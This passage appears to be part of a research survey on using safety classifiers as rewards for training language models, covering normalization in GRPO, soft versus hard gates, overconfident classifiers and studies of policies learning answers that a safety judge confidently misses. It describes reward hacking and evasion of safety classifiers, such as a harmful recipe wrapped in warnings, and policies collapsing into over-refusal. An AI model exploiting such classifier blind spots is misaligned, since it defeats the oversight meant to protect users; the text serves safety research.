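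Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, report a similar problem in image generation, which they call illusory advantage. Reward models gave nearly identical scores to similar images, and normalization turned the small gaps into large advantages. During training, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. Comparing the images in pairs and rewarding each one by its share of wins reduced the problem. But this method also replaced the reward model, so the improvement does not show how much of the hacking came from normalization. For a safety gate, rewarding wins could make the problem worse. If the classifier consistently prefers padded answers by a tiny margin, those answers win nearly every comparison, and the flat part of the curve no longer limits the incentive to pad.

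### What weakens the effect

Other sources of variation in the reward can reduce the gate's influence. In the eight-output example, helpfulness was the same for every output. Suppose instead that half the outputs at each score have a helpfulness of 0.75 and half have 0.85. The standard deviation of the rewards rises from 0.008 to 0.053, and scoring 3 instead of 2 now raises the advantage by 0.23 on average, down from 1.87. A difference of 0.1 in helpfulness raises it by 1.86. Wang proves more generally that when other reward terms vary much more than a small term, the small term's contribution to the advantage approaches zero. The gate therefore has the most influence on prompts where the helpfulness scores barely differ, such as a harmful request that the policy always refuses in much the same words.

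Rounding works only if it is coarse enough. Rounded to two decimals, the gate values are 0.98 and 1.00, and the advantages are still ±0.94. Rounded to the nearest 0.05, both gate values become 1.00 and the advantages are zero. But rounding also creates new steps. At that precision, 0.974 becomes 0.95 and 0.976 becomes 1.00, so a group that has values on both sides of a step again gets full-sized advantages.

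The small constant $\epsilon$ that most implementations add to the standard deviation also suppresses small differences if it is large enough.

| Constant $\epsilon$ | Advantages of the eight outputs |
|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | ±0.94 |
| $10^{-4}$ | ±0.92 |
| 0.01 | ±0.42 |
| 0.1 | ±0.07 |

Wang's software used $10^{-6}$ by default. With that setting, a group split between two scores one point apart keeps at least half of its full advantage until the lower score reaches about 6.5, where the gate's value is 0.999998. With $10^{-4}$, it does so until the lower score reaches about 4.2.

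The most direct remedy is to drop the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method called Dr. GRPO. The advantage is then the reward minus the group mean, or ±0.008 in the example, about one sixty-fourth of what a group with four failures and four passes gets. Liu, Chen and colleagues objected to the division because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, a reason unrelated to classifiers. They also removed a second division, by the length of each answer, which had favoured long wrong answers. In their experiments with right-or-wrong mathematics rewards, wrong answers became much shorter.

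They also assumed that $\beta = 0$, reasoning that a rule-based checker does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point. A learned safety classifier can, so a developer who copies the whole recipe for a soft gate removes one source of pressure but also gives up a safeguard.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares these methods by how they use the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO, another variant, changes which groups contribute to the update. Discarding only groups with identical rewards would not solve the problem here, because the rewards of the eight passing outputs still differ slightly. A filter would need a minimum spread well above 0.008.

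Studies of other graded rewards give some support for dropping the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise. When most of the variation in a group is noise, normalization gives that noise the same influence as a real difference. Dropping the division improved the quality and variety of answers with a learned preference reward, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups of rewards, (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.45, 0.5, 0.55), that receive similar advantages after normalization. In its experiments, removing the division sped up improvement and raised the peak reward, though a higher reward does not by itself mean less hacking.

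However, this protection depends on the gate's differences being small relative to other differences in reward. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the whole update by the recent size of the gradients. If nearly every group eventually passes and helpfulness has stopped varying, the small differences in the gate may account for most of the remaining variation in reward, and the optimizer can enlarge their effect again.

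### Normalizing each reward separately

Developers who train on several rewards sometimes object instead that GRPO discards too much information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers judged on two pass/fail criteria. If their totals are 0 and 1, GRPO assigns them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It assigns the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better answer then meets both criteria. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding them, which gives ±1.41 in the second case. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch.

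This could bring the problem back for a soft gate. The table compares the advantages of the eight outputs with varying helpfulness, two of each kind, under four methods. The last column uses helpfulness and the gate value as separate rewards and leaves out the batch-wide step, which would change every number in the same way.

| Helpfulness | Score | Hard gate, GRPO | Sigmoid, GRPO | Sigmoid, no division | Separate rewards |
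|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | −0.94 | −1.04 | −0.055 | −1.87 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.94 | −0.82 | −0.044 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.043 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.056 | 1.87 |

With separate normalization, a rise of 0.0155 in the gate value counts as much as a rise of 0.1 in helpfulness. Each reward has its own denominator, so variation in helpfulness no longer reduces the gate's effect.

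This happens only if the developers give the gate value to the algorithm as a separate reward. If they multiply it by helpfulness first, the algorithm receives a single reward and has nothing to separate. A pass/fail verdict also avoids the problem when every output in a group passes. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that turns music into programs, includes a small constant in each denominator in its formula for GDPO, so a verdict that never varies contributes exactly zero. When one objective should take priority, GDPO's designers recommend a hard gate, which counts the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a threshold.

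Yang and colleagues' experiments show why they prefer gating a reward to adjusting its weight. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often answers to AIME problems were too long. Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised accuracy on those problems from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent with GDPO and from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent with GRPO. The gate here was a check against known answers, so these results provide little evidence about fooling a classifier. Yang and colleagues also note that they designed GDPO to preserve detail in the reward, not to prevent hacking.

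The same study gives a reason not to drop the division everywhere. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Averaged over five runs, the output had the correct format 76 per cent of the time with GRPO and 81 per cent with GDPO, but 0 per cent with GRPO without the division. The format reward ranged from 0 to 1 and the correctness reward from −3 to 3, so the format reward may have had too little influence without the division. That loss of influence is intended when a gate is nearly saturated, but for outputs that still fail the gate, it could slow the learning that softening was meant to help.

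A hinge above its margin and a reward with a fixed cap avoid this trade-off on the safety score. If every output in a group lies on the flat part, the differences between them are exactly zero, and rescaling can't enlarge them. The sigmoid leaves a small difference that normalization can restore to full size, while the barrier leaves a larger one that other variation in the reward is less likely to hide.

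### Heavy-tailed errors

A ceiling has another benefit that does not depend on the exact slope. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty can keep a policy useful when the learned reward contains errors. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. The answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$, so very large values are rare but still matter.

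If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. For example, suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million outputs. With this tail, the rewards above 10,000 average 20,000. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 outputs, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, therefore gains about 20 in average reward. Its KL divergence is

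$$0.001\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}} + 0.999\log\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-8}} \approx 0.0105$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.001, so the reward far outweighs it. Yet 999 outputs in 1,000 are no better than before, and the remaining one's reward may come entirely from the error. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that reducing the penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit.

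A bounded gate does not meet the premise of the first result. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the same change in one output per 1,000 can raise the average by at most 0.001. More generally, by Pinsker's inequality, raising the average of such a reward by $\delta$ requires a KL divergence of at least $2\delta^2$, so a policy cannot gain much without measurably changing its behaviour.

The helpfulness score must also be bounded, because multiplying an enormous score by a gate value of 0.99 leaves it enormous. The curve must also apply to each output separately. Kwa and colleagues warn that putting a sigmoid around the policy's average reward does not help, since a few extreme outputs can still raise that average while the rest stay the same. A safety limit on an average, like the one Pandit and colleagues use, would have the same weakness if it relied on an unbounded score.

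The other curves offer less protection. The best value that the KL-penalized objective can reach is, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives,

$$\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{R/\beta}\right]$$

If the classifier's raw score has the $1/t^2$ tail of the example, this value is infinite for a linear term at every $\beta$, so the policy can always gain by producing more extreme scores. For the barrier $\mu\log s$, the average becomes $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s^{\mu/\beta}]$, which is finite only when $\mu/\beta$ is below 2. With $\mu = 0.1$, the KL coefficient $\beta$ must exceed 0.05 to limit how much the policy can gain. For a sigmoid or a hinge, the value is always finite.

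Tails this heavy may be uncommon. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined gave mostly normal-looking scores, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. A search for high-scoring text found sequences so improbable that producing them in 1 per cent of outputs would require 13 units of KL divergence and raise average reward by about 0.02. But a classifier can mislead a policy without extreme scores. In the eight-output example, the whole advantage came from gate values of 0.982 and 0.998.

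## Whether very high classifier scores can be trusted

If answers with a gate value of 0.998 really are safer than answers at 0.982, the incentive that remains above the threshold is harmless or even useful, and designers have little reason to flatten the curve. But the incentive is dangerous if the classifier's mistakes are concentrated among its highest scores.

Suppose a user asks a chat model which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the gating classifier gives three different answers a safety score of 0.99. The first names the products to keep apart and explains why, without quantities or instructions, and is safer than a typical passing answer. The second declines to discuss cleaning products at all, which is over-cautious because the question was harmless. The third gives a working recipe for a toxic gas between two paragraphs of warnings, so its high score is wrong.

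A helpfulness score distinguishes only the needless refusal from the other two responses. If the truly safer answer and the recipe both have a helpfulness of 0.8 and the refusal has 0.1, a multiplicative gate gives them rewards of about 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The gate discourages over-caution as long as the helpfulness scorer works, but it rewards the recipe as much as the safe answer. If the classifier's score is the whole reward, the refusal gets as much reward as the other two and is probably the easiest to learn, as the Qwen3Guard team found when Qwen3-4B began to refuse almost everything.

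### Rewarding distance from the threshold

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, deliberately reward extreme scores. They consider a system in which a safety classifier filters a model's answers and replaces the ones that fail with a refusal. Developers often train the model to get past such a filter. Ball and Haupt argue that this leaves many answers close to the cutoff, where a small error can block a harmless answer or let a harmful one through. Their method, Boundary Guidance, pays for distance from the cutoff:

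$$R = u + |t - 0.5|$$

Here $u$ is a reward model's helpfulness score and $t$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is harmful, so a safety score $s$ corresponds to $t = 1 - s$. The distance term adds 0.21 to the reward for an answer with $t = 0.29$ and 0.49 for one with $t = 0.01$. It keeps rising at the same rate as $t$ approaches 0, whereas a saturating gate would flatten. The term is equally high for a clearly harmful answer, because the filter is expected to catch it.

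The justification is a theorem about the value of the whole system. Let $U_0(t)$ be the average value of showing an answer with harm score $t$, and $U_1(t)$ the average value of blocking it. If $U_0$ never rises with $t$, $U_1$ never falls, and the two are equal at the cutoff, then the value of the better option is lowest at the cutoff and never decreases as $t$ moves away from it in either direction. For example, suppose every correct decision is worth 1 and every wrong one −1, and answers with harm score $t$ are harmful with probability $t$. Showing an answer is then worth $1-2t$ on average and blocking it $2t-1$, so the better option is worth $2|t-0.5|$, which is twice the distance term.

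These conditions depend on the classifier putting answers in the right order. Let $p(t)$ be the share of answers with harm score $t$ that really are harmful. If showing a safe answer is worth $a$ and showing a harmful one costs $c$, then

$$U_0(t) = a\,[1-p(t)] - c\,p(t), \qquad U_0'(t) = -(a+c)\,p'(t)$$

A higher harm score lowers the value of showing an answer only where $p(t)$ rises with $t$. Suppose that $p(t) = t$ as before, except below 0.05, where confident misses make 30 per cent of the answers harmful. If showing a harmless answer is worth 1 and showing a harmful one −1, showing an answer with $t$ below 0.05 is worth 0.4 on average, compared with 0.6 at $t = 0.2$. Yet the distance term adds at least 0.45 to the reward below 0.05 and 0.30 at 0.2, so training favours the more dangerous answers.

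### What Boundary Guidance did in practice

Ball and Haupt trained three Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-2-9B with GRPO, for one pass through 7,880 prompts. About half the prompts were jailbreaks, written to get around a model's safety training, and most of the rest were harmless instructions. Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, was the filter in both training and testing. GPT-4.1 was the reference judge and rated answers from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harmfulness. A blocked answer received the lowest rating on both scales.

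| Policy | Helpfulness before | After, full reward | After, classifier only | Harmfulness before | After, full reward | After, classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

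The "classifier only" runs dropped $u$ and rewarded only the distance term. They are the cleaner test of what extreme scores mean, because the distance term never exceeds 0.5, while the reward model's scores, which Ball and Haupt did not rescale, can differ by much more than that.

When the classifier alone supplied the reward, the judge rated the three larger policies as less harmful after training, and their average helpfulness barely changed. If harmful answers that the classifier confidently scored as safe had been common and easy to learn, the judge would have rated the trained models as more harmful. So in this setting, training for extreme scores mostly produced answers that a separate judge also rated as safe.

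Over-caution was the more visible problem. When trained on the classifier alone, the smallest policy came to refuse nearly every prompt, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Weaker classifiers had a similar effect on the 7B model. Training it against ShieldGemma-2B lowered helpfulness by 0.89 points and reduced judged harmfulness from 0.46 to 0.11. Training it against Granite-Guardian, which has only 125 million parameters, lowered helpfulness by 0.31 points and reduced judged harmfulness from 0.50 to 0.14. The policy seems to have raised its scores mostly by becoming less useful, rather than by fooling the weak classifiers with dangerous answers.

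GPT-4.1's scores may not fully reflect this caution. When Ball and Haupt re-evaluated the classifier-only runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, helpfulness fell by 0.24 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Gemma-2-9B, though it rose by 0.15 for Qwen2.5-14B. Harmfulness fell in all four models under both judges.

Another variant shows that Llama Guard 2 did miss harmful answers. When a classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe, this variant rewarded the model for a higher harm score, to make its answers easier to filter. The filter then blocked 305 of the 14B model's test answers, up from 33, but average harmfulness rose from 0.14 to 0.27 because other harmful answers still got through. One of them gave advice on cheating in a mathematics exam while noting that cheating is wrong. The variant rewarded high harm scores on such prompts, so it gave no reward for evading the filter there.

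Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method is justified only if the harm score roughly rises with the real chance of harm. They add that a classifier may be confidently wrong about some types of harm, and that training might then produce more of them. *Jev-as-a-Reward* calls this danger gate escape. Ball and Haupt used strong judges to catch such cases, but a judge that makes the same mistakes as the classifier would miss them too.

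The experiments also leave some doubt about the size and cause of the benefit. Each result comes from a single training run, so the paper's significance tests cover variation between prompts but not between runs. Answers stopped at 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which left little space for a recipe surrounded by warnings. Ball and Haupt compared their trained models only with untrained ones and variants of their own reward, not with a model trained on a hard gate. The gains may therefore come from learning to pass the filter, not from scoring further past the cutoff.

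### High confidence far from the training data

The theorem assumes that scores keep their meaning wherever training takes the policy. An older result about neural networks gives a reason to doubt this. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies classifiers built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its raw scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant.

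Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, and it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, with two classes, the probability of one of them is

$$\sigma(\alpha\, w\cdot x + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the differences between the two classes' weights and constants in that region. If $w \cdot x = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, the probability is 0.88 at $\alpha = 4$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 20$. The network becomes more and more certain as the input moves further from anything it learned from. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction and any number of classes, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the final region.

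The proof requires inputs of unlimited size, so it does not apply directly to a safety classifier that reads text. Hein and colleagues note that it excludes even images, because pixel values have a maximum. A text classifier reads a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so its input cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Language models also usually contain normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps a network's expected output bounded, however far the input lies from the training data. This proof covers networks of infinite width, but ordinary networks behaved the same way in the paper's small experiments. A bounded score can still be both confident and wrong, though, since a raw score of only 10 corresponds to a probability of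 0.99995.

Hein and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to reward gates, because most of them kept the images within the normal range of pixel values. The researchers trained a network to sort photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They measured its average confidence on real test images, on smoothed random noise, and on the same noise after a search that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise the confidence. They also trained two other versions of the network, one to give low confidence to random noise and the other to do so even after a search had altered the noise.

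| Input | Standard network | Trained on noise | Trained on searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise after a search | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.1. The network trained on noise is almost as overconfident as the standard one when someone searches for inputs that cause overconfidence, though it otherwise looks well behaved. All three networks misclassified between 8 and 9 per cent of the real test images, so their ordinary accuracy does not reveal the difference in overconfidence.

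The search also reversed the order of the standard network's scores. In a random pair of one real image and one searched noise image, the network was more confident about the real image only about 3.5 per cent of the time. If confidence had been a reward, nearly all the highest-reward images would have been noise. The search followed the network's gradient and did not have to produce anything useful, so it shows how misleading the highest scores can become under a strong search, but not how misleading ordinary training would make them.

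### Why accuracy on ordinary outputs does not carry over

A classifier's accuracy is an average over a particular set of outputs, and training changes which outputs the policy produces. The meaning of a score can therefore change even if the classifier doesn't.

Suppose 5,010 of a policy's first 10,000 answers to sensitive questions have safety scores above 0.99. Of these, 5,000 are safe and cautious, with a helpfulness of 0.5. The other ten contain a dangerous detail that the classifier misses, and the detail gives them a helpfulness of 0.9. A very high score is then wrong only 0.2 per cent of the time, and a test on 1,000 of the policy's answers would contain about one of those ten.

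Training the policy to the optimum under a KL penalty adds no new answers and changes only their proportions. All 5,010 answers have almost the same gate value, but the dangerous ones score 0.4 higher on helpfulness, which multiplies their odds by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 55, and dangerous answers grow to 9.8 per cent of those with very high scores. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is about 3,000 and the share is 86 per cent.

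A hard gate would produce the same shift, because all these answers pass it and helpfulness drives the shift. A soft gate makes the shift larger if the misses also score higher than the safe answers, and smaller if they score lower. In either case, test results from before training are a poor guide to what very high scores mean afterwards.

### A test outside language

Chemists have studied the same problem in computational drug design. A generator proposes molecules, a model trained on laboratory results predicts how well each would work, and the generator learns to propose molecules that score better. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) describes the flaws in these scores as relatively contained when chemists only use them to rank finished molecules, and as riskier when the generator is trained to optimise them.

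A spurious high score can be easy to recognise in this field. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (2025) gives the example of docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule binds to a protein. A generator can raise the score by attaching long, flexible chains that touch the protein in more places. The resulting molecule is harder to make and less able to pass through cell membranes, so it is a worse drug despite its higher score. Padding an answer with warnings can similarly raise its score while making it worse.

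In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested whether molecule generators exploit the particular classifier that rewards them. They took three sets of molecules with known effects on a protein, split each set into two halves, and trained three classifiers of the same type. The first learned from one half and supplied the reward, while two controls learned from the same half with a different random seed and from the other half. The rewarded score climbed, but the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. All three should have risen together if the generator were finding molecules that really worked. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators had exploited quirks of the rewarded classifier and of its training data.

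Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) replied in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* that the classifiers had disagreed before optimisation began. They repeated the experiment but held back a tenth of the molecules from all three classifiers. In the set for EGFR, a protein that many cancer drugs target, the highest rewarded scores among the held-back molecules were between 0.5 and 0.6, while the control trained on the other half of the data scored the same molecules below 0.2. Across the three sets, the average gap between these two classifiers grew with the rewarded score and reached about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. The sets were small, with 667 to 842 molecules and as few as 40 active ones, so classifiers trained on different halves learned to recognise active molecules differently.

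Simple statistics can produce a gap that grows in this way. If two classifiers' scores follow a joint normal distribution with the same mean $\mu$ and spread, and their correlation is $\rho$, then the average control score among molecules with a rewarded score of $s$ is

$$\mu + \rho\,(s-\mu)$$

With a correlation of 0.6, molecules one standard deviation above the mean on the rewarded score average 0.6 standard deviations above it on the control score, and molecules three standard deviations above average 1.8. The control score still rises with the rewarded score, but the gap between them grows from 0.4 to 1.2 even without exploitation. If safety scores behave this way, a very high score overstates how safe an answer is but is still better evidence of safety than a moderately high one. A confident miss is worse because the classifier gives a high score to a bad answer.

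To see whether the earlier disagreement could explain the whole gap, Langevin and colleagues used the held-back molecules to estimate the control score expected at each rewarded score. During optimisation, the actual control scores stayed above the lower limit of the expected range. This test is lenient because the range was wide enough to hold 95 per cent of individual molecules, but the researchers compared it with averages over many molecules. They acknowledge that their result does not rule out exploitation.

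They then built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start. For one, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. For the other, they changed the classifiers' settings so that single molecules had less influence. The gap largely disappeared. But they also started the generators from the held-back molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had used a random sample from a large database, so agreement between the classifiers may not fully explain the improvement.

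Even on these tasks, one of the generators produced molecules that chemists would not want, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur-sulphur bonds. The control classifiers rated the generators' output about as highly as the classifier used as the reward did. Agreement between classifiers trained on similar data is therefore weak evidence that a high score is correct. This matters for anyone monitoring a policy with a held-out safety classifier.

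### Limiting the reward to familiar outputs

If high scores are unreliable far from the training data, a designer can withhold the reward there. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) does this with a hard gate. Its generator optimizes three predicted properties at once: the effect on EGFR, stability in the body, and the ability to cross membranes. For each property, the method finds the molecule in the predictor's training data that is most similar to the new one. Similarity is the number of structural features the two molecules share divided by the number that appear in either, so two molecules that share 30 features out of 50 have a similarity of 0.6. The reward combines the three predictions if the similarity reaches a set threshold for every property, and is zero otherwise.

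Strict limits make the predictions more reliable, but the permitted regions for the three properties may then not overlap. Yoshizawa and colleagues repeated the whole design process with different limits, using an automatic search for the best balance between reliability and predicted quality. The search settled on similarity limits of 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43. With these limits, the generator produced molecules with a core structure typical of known EGFR drugs. When the researchers removed the approved drugs from the training data, the generator still produced one of them, gefitinib. Without the limits, the predicted properties also improved, but the molecules looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. Nobody made or tested those molecules, so the claim that their high scores were spurious rests on their distance from the data and on chemists' judgement.

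The KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting point, which is not necessarily close to the safety classifier's training data, so the penalty does not limit how far the policy's answers are from that data. If developers trained the classifier on short answers from older models, even the starting policy may write answers unlike any in the training data, and a strong penalty would keep it writing them.

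A similarity limit can also fail when small changes have large effects, and this problem would probably be worse in text. Yoshizawa and colleagues warn of activity cliffs, where two molecules with nearly the same structure have very different effects, so resemblance to familiar examples is weak evidence that a prediction is right. In an answer about medicines, changing one digit can turn a safe dose into a fatal one while leaving the text almost identical to a safe example.

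## What experiments comparing soft and hard rewards have found

Neither the Boundary Guidance runs nor the Preference as Reward experiments included a hard gate, so they do not show whether a policy behaves differently when rewarded with a classifier's score rather than only its pass/fail verdict. *Jev-as-a-Reward* makes this comparison with a safety judge, and its results favour the score. Studies of answer quality and mathematics mostly favour hard rewards, though some of them test something other than whether a safety gate should be soft or hard.

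### One safety judge, two rewards

Jev is a commercial judge that reads a prompt and an answer and returns the probability $p$ that the answer is harmful. The researchers trained some policies on this probability and others on the same probability cut at 0.5:

$$R_{\text{prob}} = 1-p, \qquad R_{\text{binary}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a safety score of $s = 1-p$, the binary reward is a hard gate at $s = 0.5$. The probability reward is linear in $s$, which makes it a sigmoid in the judge's log-odds. An answer with $p = 0.4$ receives 0.6 under the probability reward and 1 under the binary reward. Neither reward includes helpfulness, so refusing a harmful prompt receives close to the maximum under both.

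The paper uses "gate" to mean the confidence cutoff below which a second, stronger judge can take over from Jev, not a reward gate. Jev's confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, and the cutoff is 0.93, so an answer with $p$ below 0.07 is not referred. In the runs that compare the two rewards, no second judge supplied any reward, and the cutoff only determines which of Jev's errors count as confident misses.

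The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run used GRPO for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, and the main runs had a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$). About 40 per cent of the prompts were harmful. The rest were borderline or ordinary, and for these the reward was one minus Jev's probability that the answer was a refusal. The researchers ran each main condition with two random seeds, but they tried the binary reward only on Llama.

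Before training, the researchers compared Jev's verdicts with human labels on a public test set. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers and gave no confident false alarms. Two open classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, missed 15 and 16 of the same 30 answers. If the errors had been independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed only about three of them. Appending an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of safety to 801 harmful answers flipped at most 1.7 per cent of Jev's harmful verdicts and none of the confident ones.

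### The share and the amount of passed harm

During training, two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, labelled the policies' answers without supplying any reward. The share of passed harm is the proportion of harmful answers that Jev confidently passes. The amount of passed harm divides the same confident misses by all answers to harmful prompts, so

$$\text{amount} = \text{rate of harmful answers} \times \text{share}$$

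Training can reduce the amount of harm that Jev misses but raise its share of all harm, if the harm that Jev catches falls faster. The paper calls this concentration. It uses "escape" only for a statistically significant rise in the amount of missed harm.

According to Qwen3Guard, the amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, significantly in seven of them. It rose significantly in both runs that used the binary reward, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Four of the 11 probability-reward runs trained Qwen, and some of the 11 added a helpfulness term or changed the training settings. Across these 11 runs and four definitions of harm, the share of passed harm rose in 37 of 44 comparisons.

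The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 in the main Llama runs, using Qwen3Guard's labels.

| Reward | Seed | Harmful answers (%) | Share passed (%) | Amount passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 42 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 14.3 → 18.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 |
| Probability | 43 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 12.5 → 32.1 | 1.74 → 1.30 |
| Binary | 42 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 14.1 → 23.9 | 2.41 → 3.93 |
| Binary | 43 | 19.5 → 12.4 | 10.3 → 30.2 | 2.00 → 3.74 |

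The share of harmful answers that Jev confidently missed grew under both rewards, by factors of 1.3 and 2.6 in the two probability runs and 1.7 and 2.9 in the two binary runs. The rate of harmful answers fell by about 71 per cent in both probability runs, but by only 4 and 36 per cent in the binary runs. The two rewards therefore differed in how common confident misses became mostly because training removed different amounts of harm overall, and less because the share that Jev missed grew by different factors. Weak training cannot fully explain the binary results, because in the second binary run confident misses nearly doubled even though harmful answers became rarer.

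These results count against the prediction that a soft reward makes a policy pursue the classifier's errors. The probability runs combined a score that keeps rising as $p$ falls, a weak KL penalty and group normalization, which can enlarge small differences in reward. In one further run, the researchers raised the learning rate to 2.5 times its usual value, and passed harm still fell from 1.91 to 0.77 per cent.

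### Why the binary reward may have done worse

*Jev-as-a-Reward* suggests that the binary reward gave the policy a signal that was too rare and too large. The policy learns nothing from a group when all eight answers receive the same reward. On Llama, this happened in 92 per cent of the groups for harmful prompts under the binary reward, compared with 70 to 75 per cent under the probability reward. In the groups whose rewards differed, the standard deviation of the rewards over the first 50 steps averaged about 0.41 under the binary reward and 0.06 under the probability reward.

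The difference in how often the two rewards gave a signal fits the results. Each step had about 13 groups of answers to harmful prompts. Roughly one group carried a signal under the binary reward, compared with three or four under the probability reward. The size of the signal explains less, because group normalization removes most of the difference in spread between the two rewards.

But normalization keeps the order of the rewards, and the binary reward loses part of it. For example, a group might contain six refusals with $p = 0.01$, a doubtful answer with $p = 0.3$ and a plainly harmful one with $p = 0.9$.

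| Answer | Probability reward | Advantage | Binary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six refusals | 0.99 | +0.47 | 1 | +0.35 |
| Doubtful answer | 0.70 | −0.45 | 1 | +0.35 |
| Plainly harmful answer | 0.10 | −2.34 | 0 | −2.47 |

The binary reward makes the doubtful answer more likely, while the probability reward makes it less likely. A confident miss gets nearly the same reward as a refusal under both, so the probability reward does not directly discourage confident misses. It might discourage them indirectly if the habits that produce doubtful answers, such as giving partial instructions, also produce confident misses.

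The binary condition may also have changed the balance between safety and compliance. The researchers cut the reward on harmful prompts but kept the graded penalty for refusing other prompts. The signal against harm became rarer while the pressure to answer stayed the same, so the policy may have become more likely to answer. At the end of training, the binary models refused 4.8 and 2.8 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, while the probability models refused 6.0 and 7.2 per cent. That difference is consistent with this explanation but too small to establish it.

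The cutoff of 0.5 was also lenient. An answer to which Jev assigned a 40 per cent probability of being harmful still received the full reward, whereas a hard gate that required $p$ below 0.07 would have failed it. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of a hard gate from the effect of a lenient cutoff.

Other runs suggest that pass/fail rewards do not always increase the amount of harm that Jev would confidently pass. When the researchers rewarded policies with yes-or-no verdicts from gpt-4o-mini on harmful prompts, this amount rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of the changes was significant. In another condition, Llama was rewarded with Jev's probability when Jev was confident and gpt-4o-mini's verdict when it was not. Most of the reward was still graded, but the amount rose here too, though not significantly. The paper concludes that the form of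 the reward alone cannot explain this rise.

### A different classifier gave a different sign

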